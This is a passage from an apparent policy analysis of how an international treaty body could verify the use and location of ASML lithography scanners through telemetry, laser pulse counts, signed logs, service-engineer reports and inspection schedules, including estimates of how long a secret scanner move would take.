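Customers are much less willing to share data about their production. *Building a digital diagnostic assistant on shared experiences* (Roos, 2024) quotes ASML engineer Martijn van Veelen on an earlier project to diagnose performance problems. ASML found it very difficult to get the right data from customers, who considered the data highly sensitive, so it switched to building diagnostic models from its knowledge of the machine's design. ASML also says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data (Taipei Times,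 2024).

ASML's service contracts are confidential, so the last column of this table is partly guesswork.

| Record | What an inspector could learn | Does the maker get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Events and errors | Whether the scanner is running, idle or broken | Usually, if the scanner is connected |
| Software version | Whether someone has upgraded the scanner | Usually |
| Light-source pulses | Roughly how much the scanner has printed | Usually, if the laser's maker services it |
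| Wafers exposed | How many passes the scanner has made | Sometimes |
| Focus and alignment | Whether a wafer is on an early or late layer, and perhaps the size of the chips | Only if the customer agrees |
| Mask identity and dose | Which product the fab was making | Probably not, except to solve a particular problem |

Coverage also depends on who maintains the machine. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, a master's thesis that used ASML's data, studies replacements of the wafer table, the surface that holds the wafer during exposure. On older dry scanners, customers may buy a table from another supplier or skip parts of ASML's standard procedure after fitting it. ASML then cannot reliably tell when the swap happened. Only 64 confirmed swaps were available, but the thesis improved on ASML's existing method by adding productivity data and another measurement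 that did not depend on the procedure. ASML therefore has some information about how much these scanners print but can miss the replacement of a major part, so a registry could not rely on telemetry alone to keep its list of modules up to date.

### Testing ASML's claim about its EUV scanners

ASML made a much stronger claim about EUV in its presentation during the June 2026 dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML said that EUV scanners communicate with it continuously, so it can detect interruptions, abnormal activity or connection problems. Nobody outside ASML seems to have published a test of this. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a written answer to the Dutch parliament that July, Sjoerdsma (2026) declined to assess the company's statements in public.

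The claim is plausible for a stolen scanner. To move an EUV machine, engineers would have to switch off the light source, let air into the vacuum chamber and disconnect the computers, which would stop the data for at least weeks. ASML says a stopped machine can cost up to thousands of euros a minute, so a fab would rarely leave one off for that long without asking for help.

A theft would be harder to tell from an ordinary fault on the first day. ASML has not published how often its scanners lose contact for innocent reasons. It would get about ten alerts a day if each of the 314 working EUV scanners lost contact once a month, and nearly one a day if each did so once a year. Ignoring gaps shorter than 24 hours would probably remove most of these alerts at little risk, because dismantling a scanner takes days. ASML could phone the fab about the rest, or ask its own engineers on site.

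"Abnormal activity" is a vaguer category. ASML's software infers a machine's state from its logs, and someone later corrects some of the results, according to an ASML internship notice in Zero G Talent's *Data science internship improving machine state classification with machine learning*. The TU Eindhoven project on failure patterns adds that ASML's diagnostic rules often overlap and give several explanations for one failure. More importantly, these systems are designed to detect faults. A scanner secretly printing AI chips would be working normally, so ASML's software would have no fault to report.

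An alarm also needs someone to receive it. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML suffers global IT outage* reports that a failure disrupted ASML's cleanrooms, offices and support departments one Friday until the afternoon. It is unclear whether machine data also stopped arriving. If it did, every scanner would have appeared to stop reporting at once. A monitoring system should therefore store data at the fab and resend it after an outage, so that inspectors get the records late instead of losing them.

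Continuous contact would not help with scanners that are switched off. The 26 retired EUV machines presumably send no data, and neither does a new machine still in its crate. Inspectors would need seals and visits for these machines.

ASML has not made the same public claim about DUV scanners. Many of the roughly 340 immersion scanners in China probably send ASML some data, but there is no published figure for how many do or how often they lose contact. Some may be offline because their owners prefer it, and Chinese law lets the government restrict exports of data that it considers important. An inspector could treat an immersion scanner in China that sends no data as suspicious only if an agreement already required its owner to keep it connected.

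### What logs could prove

A log most easily shows that a scanner is running. The scanner's wafer records would also give the number of passes directly if they were complete and genuine.

The kind of product is much harder to identify. A standard scanner can expose a field of up to 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². An 800 mm² AI chip nearly fills that field. A fab making 100 mm² phone chips would fit about eight in the same field, so the number and size of the fields could be almost identical for the two products.

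Alignment data might help show whether a fab was printing large chips. Fabs usually put alignment marks in the narrow strips between chips, where a saw will later cut the wafer apart. A field with eight phone chips has strips through the middle, whereas a field with one large chip has them only around the edge. If a scanner kept measuring marks in the middle of the field, the fab was probably not printing a single large chip. Finding marks only around the edge would not prove much, because a fab could put them there whatever it was making. AI processors can also be built from several smaller chips, so marks in the middle would not rule them out.

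Mask records would be better evidence. Each product has its own set of masks, so the log could show that a fab used one set on 5,000 wafers. An inspector would still need to know what that set prints. The fab could let the inspector examine one or two masks chosen from the log, perhaps at low magnification, which would reveal the size of the chip and its repeated blocks but not the circuit details. Even this would require the fab's customers to accept more disclosure than they do now.

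### Checking the passes against laser pulses

Inspectors could check the number of passes in a log against the laser's pulse count, which the fab has less control over. DUV lasers wear out with use, so their makers already count pulses. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2009 describes service contracts that include continuous monitoring and whose cost rises with the number of pulses. A maker that bills by pulse count has a commercial reason to count accurately. Photonics Media's *OnPulse Support Service* (2007) reports that Cymer's service included remote monitoring when it launched. Gigaphoton, Cymer's competitor, also offers real-time monitoring, according to its *Next-Generation ArF Excimer Laser, Model GT63A*.

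The calculation is:

passes = total pulses / (fields per wafer × exposure time per field × pulses per second)

An immersion scanner fires about 28,800 laser pulses in each pass over a wafer if it exposes 96 fields for 0.05 seconds each at 6,000 pulses a second. Cymer lists that pulse rate for its immersion lasers. The field count comes from ASML slides on one of its EUV machines, and an immersion scanner printing full-size fields would need about as many. The exposure time is an assumption.

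That assumption fits the scanner's speed. At 275 wafers an hour, the machine spends about 13 seconds on each wafer, during which the laser could fire at most 78,500 times. Firing 28,800 times would take a little over a third of that time. The scanner needs the rest to move between fields and exchange wafers.

EEJournal's *Cymer introduces new technology to installed argon fluoride light sources* equates 30 billion pulses with seven or eight months of use in a high-volume fab, or about 48 billion pulses a year. At 28,800 pulses per pass, that is 1.67 million passes a year, about 15 percent more than the 1.45 million in the middle case for an immersion scanner.

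Suppose the fab declares that this scanner helped make 36,000 wafers, with 40 passes each. That is 1.44 million passes. The table compares this figure with the pulse count for three values of pulses per pass.

| Pulses per pass | Passes from 48 billion pulses | Difference from the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2.00 million | 560,000 extra, or 14,000 wafers |
| 28,800 | 1.67 million | 227,000 extra, or 5,700 wafers |
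| 36,000 | 1.33 million | 107,000 too few |

With the middle value, the fab has 5,700 unexplained wafers, enough for about 113,000 AI chips at 20 good chips per wafer. But the discrepancy disappears if each pass takes 25 percent more pulses, so published figures are not precise enough to support an accusation.

Inspectors could get a better value for the pulses per pass by measuring it. They would read the laser's counter before and after watching the fab expose 100 wafers with a known recipe. They would have to repeat this for each common recipe, because some layers need more light than others, and again after any upgrade. Wakana describes a newer Gigaphoton laser that fires 6,750 times a second, which would add 12.5 percent to the pulses per pass if the exposure time stayed the same. A dishonest fab might use a higher dose than usual while inspectors were watching, so that each pass seemed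 to need more pulses. Inspectors should therefore repeat some measurements during unannounced visits.

Even after calibration, the two counts would never match exactly, because fabs run test wafers, strip and reprint wafers that come out badly, and fire the lasers during tuning. If these uses left an uncertainty of 3 percent, a fab could hide about 43,000 passes a year on each scanner, enough for 1,080 wafers or nearly 22,000 AI chips. With 20 scanners, it could hide over 400,000 chips a year. The check would expose a fab that left a large share of its wafers out of the log, but it could miss a smaller programme that still mattered.

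Like any count of passes, the check also would not expose a fab that logged every pass and lied about the product.

### Cutting off or faking the data

The simplest way to cheat is to disconnect a scanner and claim that the network failed. An agreement could discourage this by treating missing data as grounds for an inspection. For example, if a scanner sent no data for more than a day, the fab would have to admit inspectors within the next few days and give them the records stored on the machine.

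A more careful operator would keep sending data but falsify them. It could delete the entries for forbidden wafers, replay the records of an ordinary month, or connect a computer that imitated a scanner. Digital signatures would make all of these harder. A secure chip inside the scanner would sign each record with a secret key, and each record would include a short fingerprint, or hash, of the one before. If anyone deleted or altered a record, the hashes would no longer match. To prevent replays, the treaty body could issue an unpredictable number each day for the scanner to include in that day's records.

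A signature protects a record only after the scanner has signed it. If a fab put a phone chip's label on the mask for an AI chip, the scanner would sign a false entry. A state that extracted the signing key could sign any record, and the scanner's maker might be able to as well. Older scanners probably lack a suitable signing chip, so the treaty body would have to attach a sealed recorder to them. An operator could then try to feed the recorder false data through its cable.

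Inspectors could reduce this problem by installing their own sensors. A sealed light detector where the beam leaves the laser could count pulses without using the scanner's software. A power meter would be even less intrusive. The laser's power use should rise and fall with each field, so the meter might record 96 short bursts and a pause for every wafer. These readings would show how busy the scanner was without revealing anything about the circuit being printed.

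Some evidence suggests that electrical measurements can be used this way. Slides from a talk at the University of Sydney (2022) describe dividing a machine's electrical readings into phases and fitting a curve to each, which serves as a signature of normal behaviour. The best classifier in the slides was right 99.23 percent of the time, though accuracy on a scanner might be higher or lower. At 99.23 percent, a classifier would still get about 11,000 of 1.45 million passes a year wrong, so inspectors would have to look at totals rather than single passes.

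Supplies offer another check, because a scanner that prints more uses more of them. Tsushima reports that new electrodes extend the life of a Gigaphoton laser chamber from 60 billion pulses to 70 billion. At 48 billion pulses a year, a fab would replace the chamber every 15 to 17 months. According to its filing, Cymer gives customers a discount for returning used chambers, so it may be able to examine their wear. But a fab that hid 10 percent of its pulses would need a new chamber only about a month and a half early, which could easily be normal variation.

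Laser gas purchases are less useful as evidence than they used to be, because they no longer track scanner use closely. Silicon Semiconductor reports that one Cymer system lengthened the interval between refills from 100 million pulses to 2 billion, so a busy scanner would need about 24 refills a year instead of 480. *Advances in DUV light source sustainability* (Roman, Kanawade and colleagues, 2017) describes how fabs can also recycle the gas. Photoresist would probably be a better measure. Every lithography pass needs a fresh coat, and @lithos_graphein notes that most resist comes from Japan, so a Chinese fab would not control the suppliers' sales records. However, a state planning to cheat could stockpile resist first.

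Each of these checks is weak alone, but together they are harder to evade. To hide 10 percent of a scanner's passes, an operator would have to change the wafer log, the pulse counter and the power readings to match, and also explain its purchases of resist.

### Remote disabling

The link that a fab uses to send out data may also let it receive remote commands. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines. A fuller version in the Taipei Times said that ASML could remotely force an EUV scanner to shut down and had reassured the Dutch government about this ability. The same people said that EUV scanners need so much upkeep that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts.

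ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) reports that two days later, Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told a lawmaker that a remote shutdown was possible. But Wu was speaking generally about machines connected to the internet, and did not describe any function in ASML's scanners. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government seems to have confirmed such a function since. The reports are believable, because a company that can change a machine's software remotely can probably stop the machine too. But they concern EUV scanners, and are not evidence that ASML could shut down the DUV scanners in China.

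A treaty body that wanted to stop a stolen scanner could not rely on a remote shutdown function, since a thief would disconnect the machine before moving it. Designers could get around this by making each scanner stop unless it received a new authorisation code every month. But whoever issued the codes could then halt a country's chip production, and few governments would accept that.

Even the suspicion of a shutdown function would make a monitoring link less reliable. A government that expected sanctions or a war would have good reason to disconnect its scanners, whether or not it was cheating. The data would then stop during a crisis, when inspectors most needed them, and inspectors could infer very little from the gap. Assurances from the maker might not help much. ASML denied in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) that it had offered to act on any government's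 behalf, but a Chinese fab would have no way to check.

A better solution would be to keep monitoring separate from maintenance. The sealed recorder could send its data through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the fab's end and only a receiver at the other, so nobody could send a command back through it. A fab employee could type the treaty body's daily number into the recorder by hand, so the treaty body could still detect replayed data. The fab would use a different connection for remote repairs and could switch it off at any time without interrupting the monitoring.

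A hidden shutdown command could still arrive in a software update, even one an engineer carried in by hand. The fab could lower this risk by running each update on one scanner for a month before installing it on the rest, and by keeping the previous version in case the fab needs to restore it.

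## What vendor service engineers can see inside a fab

A scanner's maker employs or contracts field service engineers to install, maintain and repair its machines, and to carry software updates into the fab by hand. These engineers could check things that remote data cannot prove, such as whether the scanner sending the data is the one in the registry.

### What the engineers do

When a new scanner arrives in crates, engineers level the frame, fit the modules, connect power, water and gas, and align the optics. Then they print test wafers and adjust the machine until its focus and overlay meet the specification. They repeat some of this calibration throughout the scanner's life, because parts drift as they warm up and wear. During scheduled maintenance they clean the machine and replace parts that are likely to fail soon. After a breakdown they read the error logs, find the faulty part and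 replace it. ASML keeps spare parts near its customers and says it meets more than 99 percent of requests for them within 24 hours.

Engineers from companies other than ASML sometimes do part of the servicing. For example, ASML does not own the laser maker Gigaphoton, so a visit from one of its engineers could independently confirm that a DUV scanner was in place. EUV scanners offer less opportunity for this kind of check. Trumpf supplies their lasers, but its head of service says in *The reliability of our products is crucial* (Schilling) that it trains ASML's staff to do over 95 percent of the servicing themselves.

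ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff, including specialists who help fabs tune their processes. It doesn't publish an exact count of the machines they support, but its *2025 Annual Report* says that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use. If that means about 300 EUV scanners, 1,300 immersion scanners and 3,000 dry and older machines, ASML has roughly two support staff per machine. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so at any moment there might be one person at work for every two or three machines. The true ratio of staff to machines is probably lower, because the same staff also support ASML's measuring machines.

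### How often they visit

CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) says that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and attributes the figure to one unnamed expert in semiconductor manufacturing. The American Enterprise Institute repeats the figure but cites only CNAS, so it isn't a second source. Both US think tanks want to end this servicing in China, and a short interval makes a ban look more effective.

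ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The article draws on conversations with people in government and industry.

Both accounts could be right if six months is the interval between major services on a single scanner. A fab with 20 immersion scanners would then need 40 major services a year, or one every nine days. If each took two engineers three days, they would take 240 working days in total, more than a full-time job, not counting repairs.

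An engineer who works in the same hall every day would probably notice a missing scanner within a week, but one who comes only for major services might not find out for six months, when the scanner could already be finishing its first wafers somewhere else.

ASML does not publish how often its engineers work on each kind of machine, so the intervals in this table are estimates.

| Class | Who probably does the work | Hands-on visits to each scanner |
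|---|---|---|
| EUV | ASML engineers at or near the fab | Several a week |
| Immersion, in a large fab | ASML engineers or subcontractors, with the fab's own technicians | One every week or two, plus a major service about every six months |
| Dry and older | The fab's technicians, independent firms, or ASML when called | A few a year, possibly none by ASML |

EUV machines rely most on vendor engineers because they need ongoing maintenance by ASML's own employees, according to ASML statements reported in Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. For other scanners, the need for vendor engineers depends largely on the skill of the fab's own team. ASML trains customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and a fab with a skilled team can handle more of the routine work itself.

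### What an engineer learns on a visit

A service engineer working on a scanner can see that it is on site and whether it runs. To order the right part, the engineer needs to know the scanner's model, upgrades and software version. The engineer can also estimate how much the scanner has printed since the last visit by comparing the laser's pulse counter with its earlier reading. Worn parts give a rougher estimate.

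Engineers might also find parts that ASML did not supply. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarises a Financial Times report that fabs have obtained wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems through secondary channels and had independent engineers fit them. An ASML engineer who opened one of these scanners would probably notice an unfamiliar part or a serial number that isn't in ASML's records. But the fab could keep using the independent engineers, so ASML's staff may rarely see the most heavily altered scanners.

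An engineer walks past other machines on the way to the one being serviced. Each scanner in a modern fab usually connects to a track, a machine that coats wafers with photoresist and develops them after exposure, so a track without a scanner would stand out. The engineer might also notice an unregistered Chinese-made scanner.

A service engineer can't see most of what would identify an AI chip. Masks travel in closed pods, and a fab can remove its own wafers before the engineer arrives and supply blank ones for testing. An engineer investigating an overlay fault may need to see the fields and alignment marks, but those are weak evidence of what the product is. The engineer also learns nothing about locked areas of the site or about other fabs that have never asked ASML for help.

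### Turning visits into reports

A treaty body could ask for a short signed record after every visit, not only after repairs that break a seal. The record would give the date, the scanner's location, the serial numbers of the frame and of any module the engineer worked on, the software version, the pulse count, the condition of the seals, and the parts that went in and out.

The record should leave out masks, recipes, products and neighbouring machines. Inspectors would lose some useful information, but few fabs would admit an engineer whose job included noting what else was in the room.

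Engineers would send the completed record directly to the treaty body, because they should not have to decide what is suspicious. The treaty body's staff would compare the record with the registry and the previous visit's record, then ask the fab about any mismatch.

| Anomaly | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner is not in its registered position | The fab moved it and reported the move late | Call the fab the same day and send an inspector if it cannot explain |
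| A module's serial number does not match the registry | Someone forgot to record a repair | Ask for the repair record and the old module |
| A part did not come from the maker | The fab bought a cheaper spare | Check whether it makes the scanner faster or more accurate |
| The pulse count is much higher than the declared output implies | Test wafers or laser tuning | Compare it with the exposure logs |
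| Visits stop | The fab's own technicians have taken over | Inspect the scanner within a few weeks |

One record every two weeks for each EUV and immersion scanner would add up to about 34,000 to 47,000 records a year. If 1 percent contained a mismatch, the treaty body would have to resolve roughly 340 to 470 queries a year, which a small office could manage.

### Who the engineers in China are

Most of the people filing these records in China would be Chinese. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire engineers locally instead of sending Dutch or Japanese ones, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. ASML does send some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for particular jobs. Americans are largely absent. In October 2022, ASML told its US employees, including foreign nationals living in the United States, to stop serving customers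 in China until further notice, according to an internal email that TechCentral quotes.

Local engineers know the fabs well, but some may hope to work for them. ChinaTalk expects that if ASML left China, its engineers would stay and repair the same machines for higher pay. An engineer who expected this would have good reason not to upset a future employer. If ASML used subcontractors, it might see only the paperwork that another Chinese company chose to pass on.

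ASML also has strong reasons to keep its staff in China away from EUV technology. The country has no EUV scanners for them to service, and export controls can cover technical knowledge as well as equipment. ChinaTalk quotes an ASML job advertisement requiring field engineers to be legally authorised to access technology controlled under US export rules. SCMP's *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML says ex-employee in China stole proprietary tech* reports that a former employee in China took data about ASML's technology.

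Keeping EUV knowledge from these engineers protects ASML's secrets but limits what they could report. They would probably recognise a complete EUV scanner by its size and vacuum chamber, but they might not recognise a component such as a tin-droplet generator if they saw one in an open crate.

### Legal risks for engineers

An engineer who reports what they see inside a Chinese fab could go to prison. China widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents, data and other items related to national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. Prosecutors could plausibly treat a record of which scanners SMIC runs and how heavily it uses them as related to national security. China's Data Security Law also forbids anyone from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

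Local staff have been vulnerable to detention in other industries. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, a US firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Mintz said two years later that all five were free. A foreign passport does not reliably protect employees either. In 2025, a Beijing court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drugmaker Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage.

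If China joined the treaty, it could remove much of this risk by making the visit record a lawful disclosure. Engineers could send each record to a Chinese government office and the treaty body at the same time, so that nobody could accuse them of reporting in secret. But the law would protect only the information required in the record. An engineer who mentioned a suspicious crate in the next hall would still be in danger, even though inspectors would badly want to know about it.

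Without a treaty, engineers would have no such protection, and a report to the Dutch or US government could look very much like spying.

### How fabs could limit what engineers see

Fabs control when engineers enter, which route they take and who escorts them. A fab could also ask ASML to replace an engineer whose records it didn't like. ASML might agree in order to keep the fab's business, since it earned €5.25 billion from service and upgrades in the first half of 2026, or 29 percent of its sales. Similarly, in September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced nuclear inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. A scanner treaty could require fabs to explain each rejection of an engineer and to allow an inspection after, say, the second rejection in a year.

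A fab could also stop calling ASML for service. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a Chinese technology news story, reports that Chinese fabs are quickly building up their own maintenance teams. It says ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in front of a US under secretary of state that DUV scanners would keep running without ASML's engineers because other technicians would take over. The article adds that ASML would no longer know what condition the machines were in. If the MATCH Act ended servicing at China's leading fabs, a treaty body would lose ASML's reports from the fabs it most wanted to watch.

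### Comparison with IAEA inspectors

Service engineers would visit far more often than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA makes about 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year to some 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of two or three each. An engineer who visited an immersion scanner every two weeks would see it 26 times a year.

IAEA inspectors can choose what to check, take their own measurements and, at some plants, arrive without warning. They have legal immunity for their official work. A service engineer works on the machine that the fab wants repaired, usually at a time the fab has agreed to, and has no such immunity.

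More visits also help less if the same pressures affect all of them. Suppose a fab has secretly swapped a module, and each visit has a 10 percent chance of producing an honest report of it. If the visits are independent, 26 visits have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one honest report. If the same frightened engineer makes every visit, 26 visits may be no more likely to produce one than a single visit.

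The treaty body could reduce this problem by sending its own inspectors along on a random 2 percent of visits. That would mean about 700 to 900 joint visits a year worldwide, or around ten at a fab with 20 scanners. The inspector would read the serial numbers and compare them with earlier records, which could expose a false entry without an engineer having to accuse anyone. Each scanner would have only a 41 percent chance of a joint visit within a year, so inspectors should also read the frame numbers of the other scanners in the hall.

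## Moving a scanner in secret

To hide a scanner from inspectors, a state would have to take it apart, carry it somewhere else and get it printing again. The time this takes determines how often inspectors need to visit. Outsiders could notice signs of the move at almost every stage.

### Moving an EUV scanner

In the best-documented move, Intel openly sent an EUV scanner in 2022 from its development fab in Oregon to Fab 34, a new factory in Leixlip, Ireland. In Chen's forum thread *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*, another member called the move the first for any EUV system. Intel described shipping older tools between its fabs as normal practice.

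The slowest part was preparing the new building, which took 18 months of design and construction, according to Engineers Ireland. Intel made the ceiling 10 feet higher than usual to fit the cranes that lower the machine onto its pedestal. The scanner and its support equipment occupy four levels and need about 700 connections for power, water, gases and chemicals. Preparing for the scanner's arrival took 20,000 hours of work, about as much as ten people do in a year.

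At the old site, engineers have to shut down the light source, clean out the tin, drain the cooling water and flush the gas lines. Compound Semiconductor's *Productively Managing Equipment Relocations* (2016) gives the usual sequence for fab equipment. Before switching a machine off, the movers record its condition and copy its software. After decontaminating it, they disconnect and cap every utility line, label and wrap the loose parts, and crate the rest. The same people reassemble it if possible.

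Intel's scanner filled four Boeing 747 freighters and more than 35 trucks, in pieces of up to 15 tonnes. A new machine delivered to Oregon needed three 747s, 20 trucks and 40 freight containers, according to Intel's *EUV*. VRR, which makes air cargo containers, spent several years developing a container for ASML that can hold the weight of three double-decker buses (VRR, 2022). Vibration from the road can shatter the mirrors inside chipmaking machines, so the machines travel on trucks with air suspension. Planes also brake harder on short runways, which can limit the choice of airport, according to Semiconductor Digest.

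Intel's EUV scanner reached Leixlip, Ireland, in March 2022 but did not produce EUV light until that December, according to I-Connect007's *First EUV Light Marks Intel 4 Milestone in Ireland* (2022). More than 100 ASML staff helped install it. Intel was still fitting out the fab during those nine months, so a team in a hurry could probably install a scanner faster.

Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, brought in its first EUV scanner on 25 December 2024 and exposed a wafer 14 weeks later, on 1 April 2025. Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, called this unprecedented, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Unveils 2nm Progress* (2025). Slides by Koike (2025) show the first batch of prototype wafers starting on 16 June, another 11 weeks later. The larger High-NA machines may take about as long. ASML had shipped the first of a new High-NA model by 23 July 2025, according to van Gerven's *ASML ships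 first high-NA EUV production scanner* (2025). Van Gerven also reported that Intel had finished its acceptance tests on that model by 16 December, about 21 weeks later.

Rapidus was installing a new machine, so moving one already in use would also take time to dismantle and ship it. If that took four weeks, a stolen EUV scanner would be out of production for about 29 weeks, even in a fab that was ready for it.

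### Moving an immersion scanner

An immersion scanner is smaller than an EUV scanner, has no vacuum chamber, and doesn't need a purpose-built crane. To move one, engineers drain its water, flush the toxic fluorine from its laser, clamp the stages and optics, and crate the modules. They later realign the modules on a new pedestal.

Neither makers nor movers seem to have published a timetable for moving a scanner, so all the immersion times in the table and the first three weekly figures for EUV are estimates. The immersion stages after shutdown add up to between 6 and 12 weeks and might need 10 to 20 people.

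| Stage | EUV | Immersion | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the new site | 18 months | A few months | Orders for pedestals, cranes, gas lines and pure-water equipment |
| Shutdown, draining and decontamination | 1 week | ½–1 week | A lost data link; a contractor's decontamination certificate |
| Dismantling and crating | 2 weeks | 1–2 weeks | Broken seals; an order for transport frames |
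| Freight | 1 week | ½–1 week | Air-suspension trucks, chartered freighters, customs papers |
| Reassembly and alignment | 14 weeks | 3–5 weeks | Specialists travelling to a site with no registered scanner |
| Requalification | 11 weeks | 1–3 weeks | A service engineer finding the old bay empty; parts orders from a new address |

The first stage lasts longest, but its signs are the least specific, because legitimate fabs also order pedestals and pure-water equipment. The track that works alongside the scanner might be a better clue, because it is shipped separately. Intel's track reached Leixlip in January 2022, about two months before the scanner (Intel, 2022).

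Freight records would help most when a scanner crosses a border. A move within one country creates no customs records and may not require an aircraft, and a government could tell the trucking company to keep the move secret. The government could also pause the move partway, because movers can store chipmaking equipment. Business West describes one such storage space, a contractor's "warm room" in Bristol that is kept at 18 to 23°C and filled with nitrogen.

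Honest owners could use the same records to clear themselves. BELFOR, which cleans used chipmaking equipment, documents its test results in a written declaration. Kuehne+Nagel (2025), a freight company, describes sending a lithography machine from the United States to Taiwan with GPS and temperature tracking. An owner who had reported a move could give inspectors both records, and inspectors would have reason to ask more questions if the owner had neither.

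### Whether a state would need the maker's help

During the June 2026 dispute, ASML argued that customers cannot dismantle, transport and reinstall an EUV scanner without its direct help. Tom's Hardware attributes this to the specialised logistics and handling involved. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), ASML also considers it nearly impossible to move a scanner unnoticed, because the machines are so large and need constant servicing.

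The evidence from real moves fits the first claim. Even Intel, one of the world's most experienced chipmakers, relied on ASML's staff in Ireland. ASML's *Upgrade Install and Relocation Engineer* advertises a job relocating EUV systems at US fabs, with responsibilities from unloading to final testing. ASML's relocation service, described in its *Customer support*, includes rental of the transport equipment, so customers don't necessarily own it.

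But this only shows that customers who can call ASML do so, not what a government could manage if it had decided to do without ASML. Outside firms already do some of the heavy work. Rigotec's *Transport and Support in Installing ASML Machines* describes 70 to 80 of the company's employees laying pedestals and moving ASML's machines at Fab 34 over 60 months. A skilled crew like this could probably get an EUV scanner out of a building and onto trucks, at some risk to the mirrors.

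Making the scanner print again would be much harder, because engineers would have to realign the mirrors and get the tin droplets, laser and vacuum system working together. They would probably need previous experience doing this, and nearly everyone with that experience works or used to work for ASML. A state could hire some of those people. ASML's claim is therefore convincing for a fab's ordinary staff, less convincing for a government with former ASML engineers, and least convincing for a thief who only wanted to study the machine or strip it for parts.

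Much of the skill needed to move DUV machines already exists outside the companies that make them. GCE, an independent firm, offers to remove, crate and transport old Canon FPA-3000 machines, and has the hardware to lock their moving parts in place. Owners of ASML's PAS 5500 often sell their machines directly to other chipmakers, according to *Three decades of PAS 5500* (Hofman, 2021). But both models are older and simpler than immersion scanners, and owners who sell directly may still hire ASML for the move. In Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN AT:1100*, the seller of a used dry scanner mentions that ASML and Cymer removed it, presumably because this reassures buyers. That scanner comes without its hard disk, so a buyer would have to get the software elsewhere.

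The best evidence that China could move an immersion scanner without ASML is the report that independent engineers there have fitted new stages and optics to these machines. Anyone who can do that and restore the machine's accuracy has most of the skills needed to reinstall one. Inspectors should therefore assume that such a move is possible, and that ASML might not find out until an engineer next came to service the scanner.

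### How often inspectors would have to visit

Suppose that a scanner is out of production for M weeks during a move, and that inspectors come every I weeks on a fixed schedule. If the move starts on a random day, the chance that inspectors find the bay empty while the scanner is still out of production is M/I, or 1 if M is larger than I. The chance that it is already printing elsewhere before anyone looks is:

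P = 1 − M/I (or 0 if M is larger than I)

A state planning a theft would not choose a random day. It would start just after a visit and have a head start of I − M weeks. Unannounced visits would remove this advantage. If they are equally likely on any day and average one every I weeks, the chance that none happens during the move is:

P = e^(−M/I)

| Length of move | Time between visits | Already printing, fixed visits and random start | Head start if the move begins just after a fixed visit | Already printing, unannounced visits |
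|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (fast immersion) | 13 weeks | 54% | 7 weeks | 63% |
| 12 weeks (slow immersion) | 13 weeks | 8% | 1 week | 40% |
| 29 weeks (EUV) | 13 weeks | 0% | None | 11% |
| 6 weeks (fast immersion) | 26 weeks | 77% | 20 weeks | 79% |
| 12 weeks (slow immersion) | 26 weeks | 54% | 14 weeks | 63% |
| 29 weeks (EUV) | 26 weeks | 0% | None | 33% |

Fixed visits every six months would be frequent enough to catch a missing EUV scanner before it printed anything useful, but not a missing immersion scanner. Purely random visits sometimes leave long gaps by chance. Inspectors could avoid both problems by making unannounced visits no more than 13 weeks apart.

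A scanner's first chips are finished well after it starts printing. If a wafer takes three months to go through all its layers, a state that began a six-week move just after an inspection would finish its first chips in about week 19. Inspectors who returned in week 13 would find the empty bay six weeks before those chips were finished. If they returned in week 26, the scanner would have had seven weeks of output, or about 97,000 AI chips at the middle rate of 720,000 a year.

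A secret fab might work faster than this. According to Koike's slides, Rapidus processed its first batch in under 13 days, although those wafers were for testing transistors and had no finished processors on them. Visits should therefore be a backup to seals that report a move as it starts.

### Decoys

The calculation assumes that inspectors notice an empty bay, but a state might put a dummy in it. If inspectors visited every 13 weeks and the dummy fooled them one time in five, it would delay discovery by an average of about three weeks. It would have a 4 percent chance of fooling them on two visits in a row. In the six-week example, fooling inspectors just once would give the state seven weeks of output, the same as it would get if they visited every six months.

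An inspector could expose an empty shell by asking the fab to print a test wafer. If the fab said the machine was broken, the inspector could read its modules' serial numbers and come back after the repair.

A working dry scanner would make a better decoy, because a registry limited to EUV and immersion machines would not list it. But the AT:1100, a dry scanner listed on Moov's site, processes 93 wafers an hour, so it would take about 16 minutes to process a carrier of 25. An immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour takes five and a half minutes. The inspector could time one carrier with a watch, then check for the water supply that a dry scanner lacks.

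### False reports of scrapping

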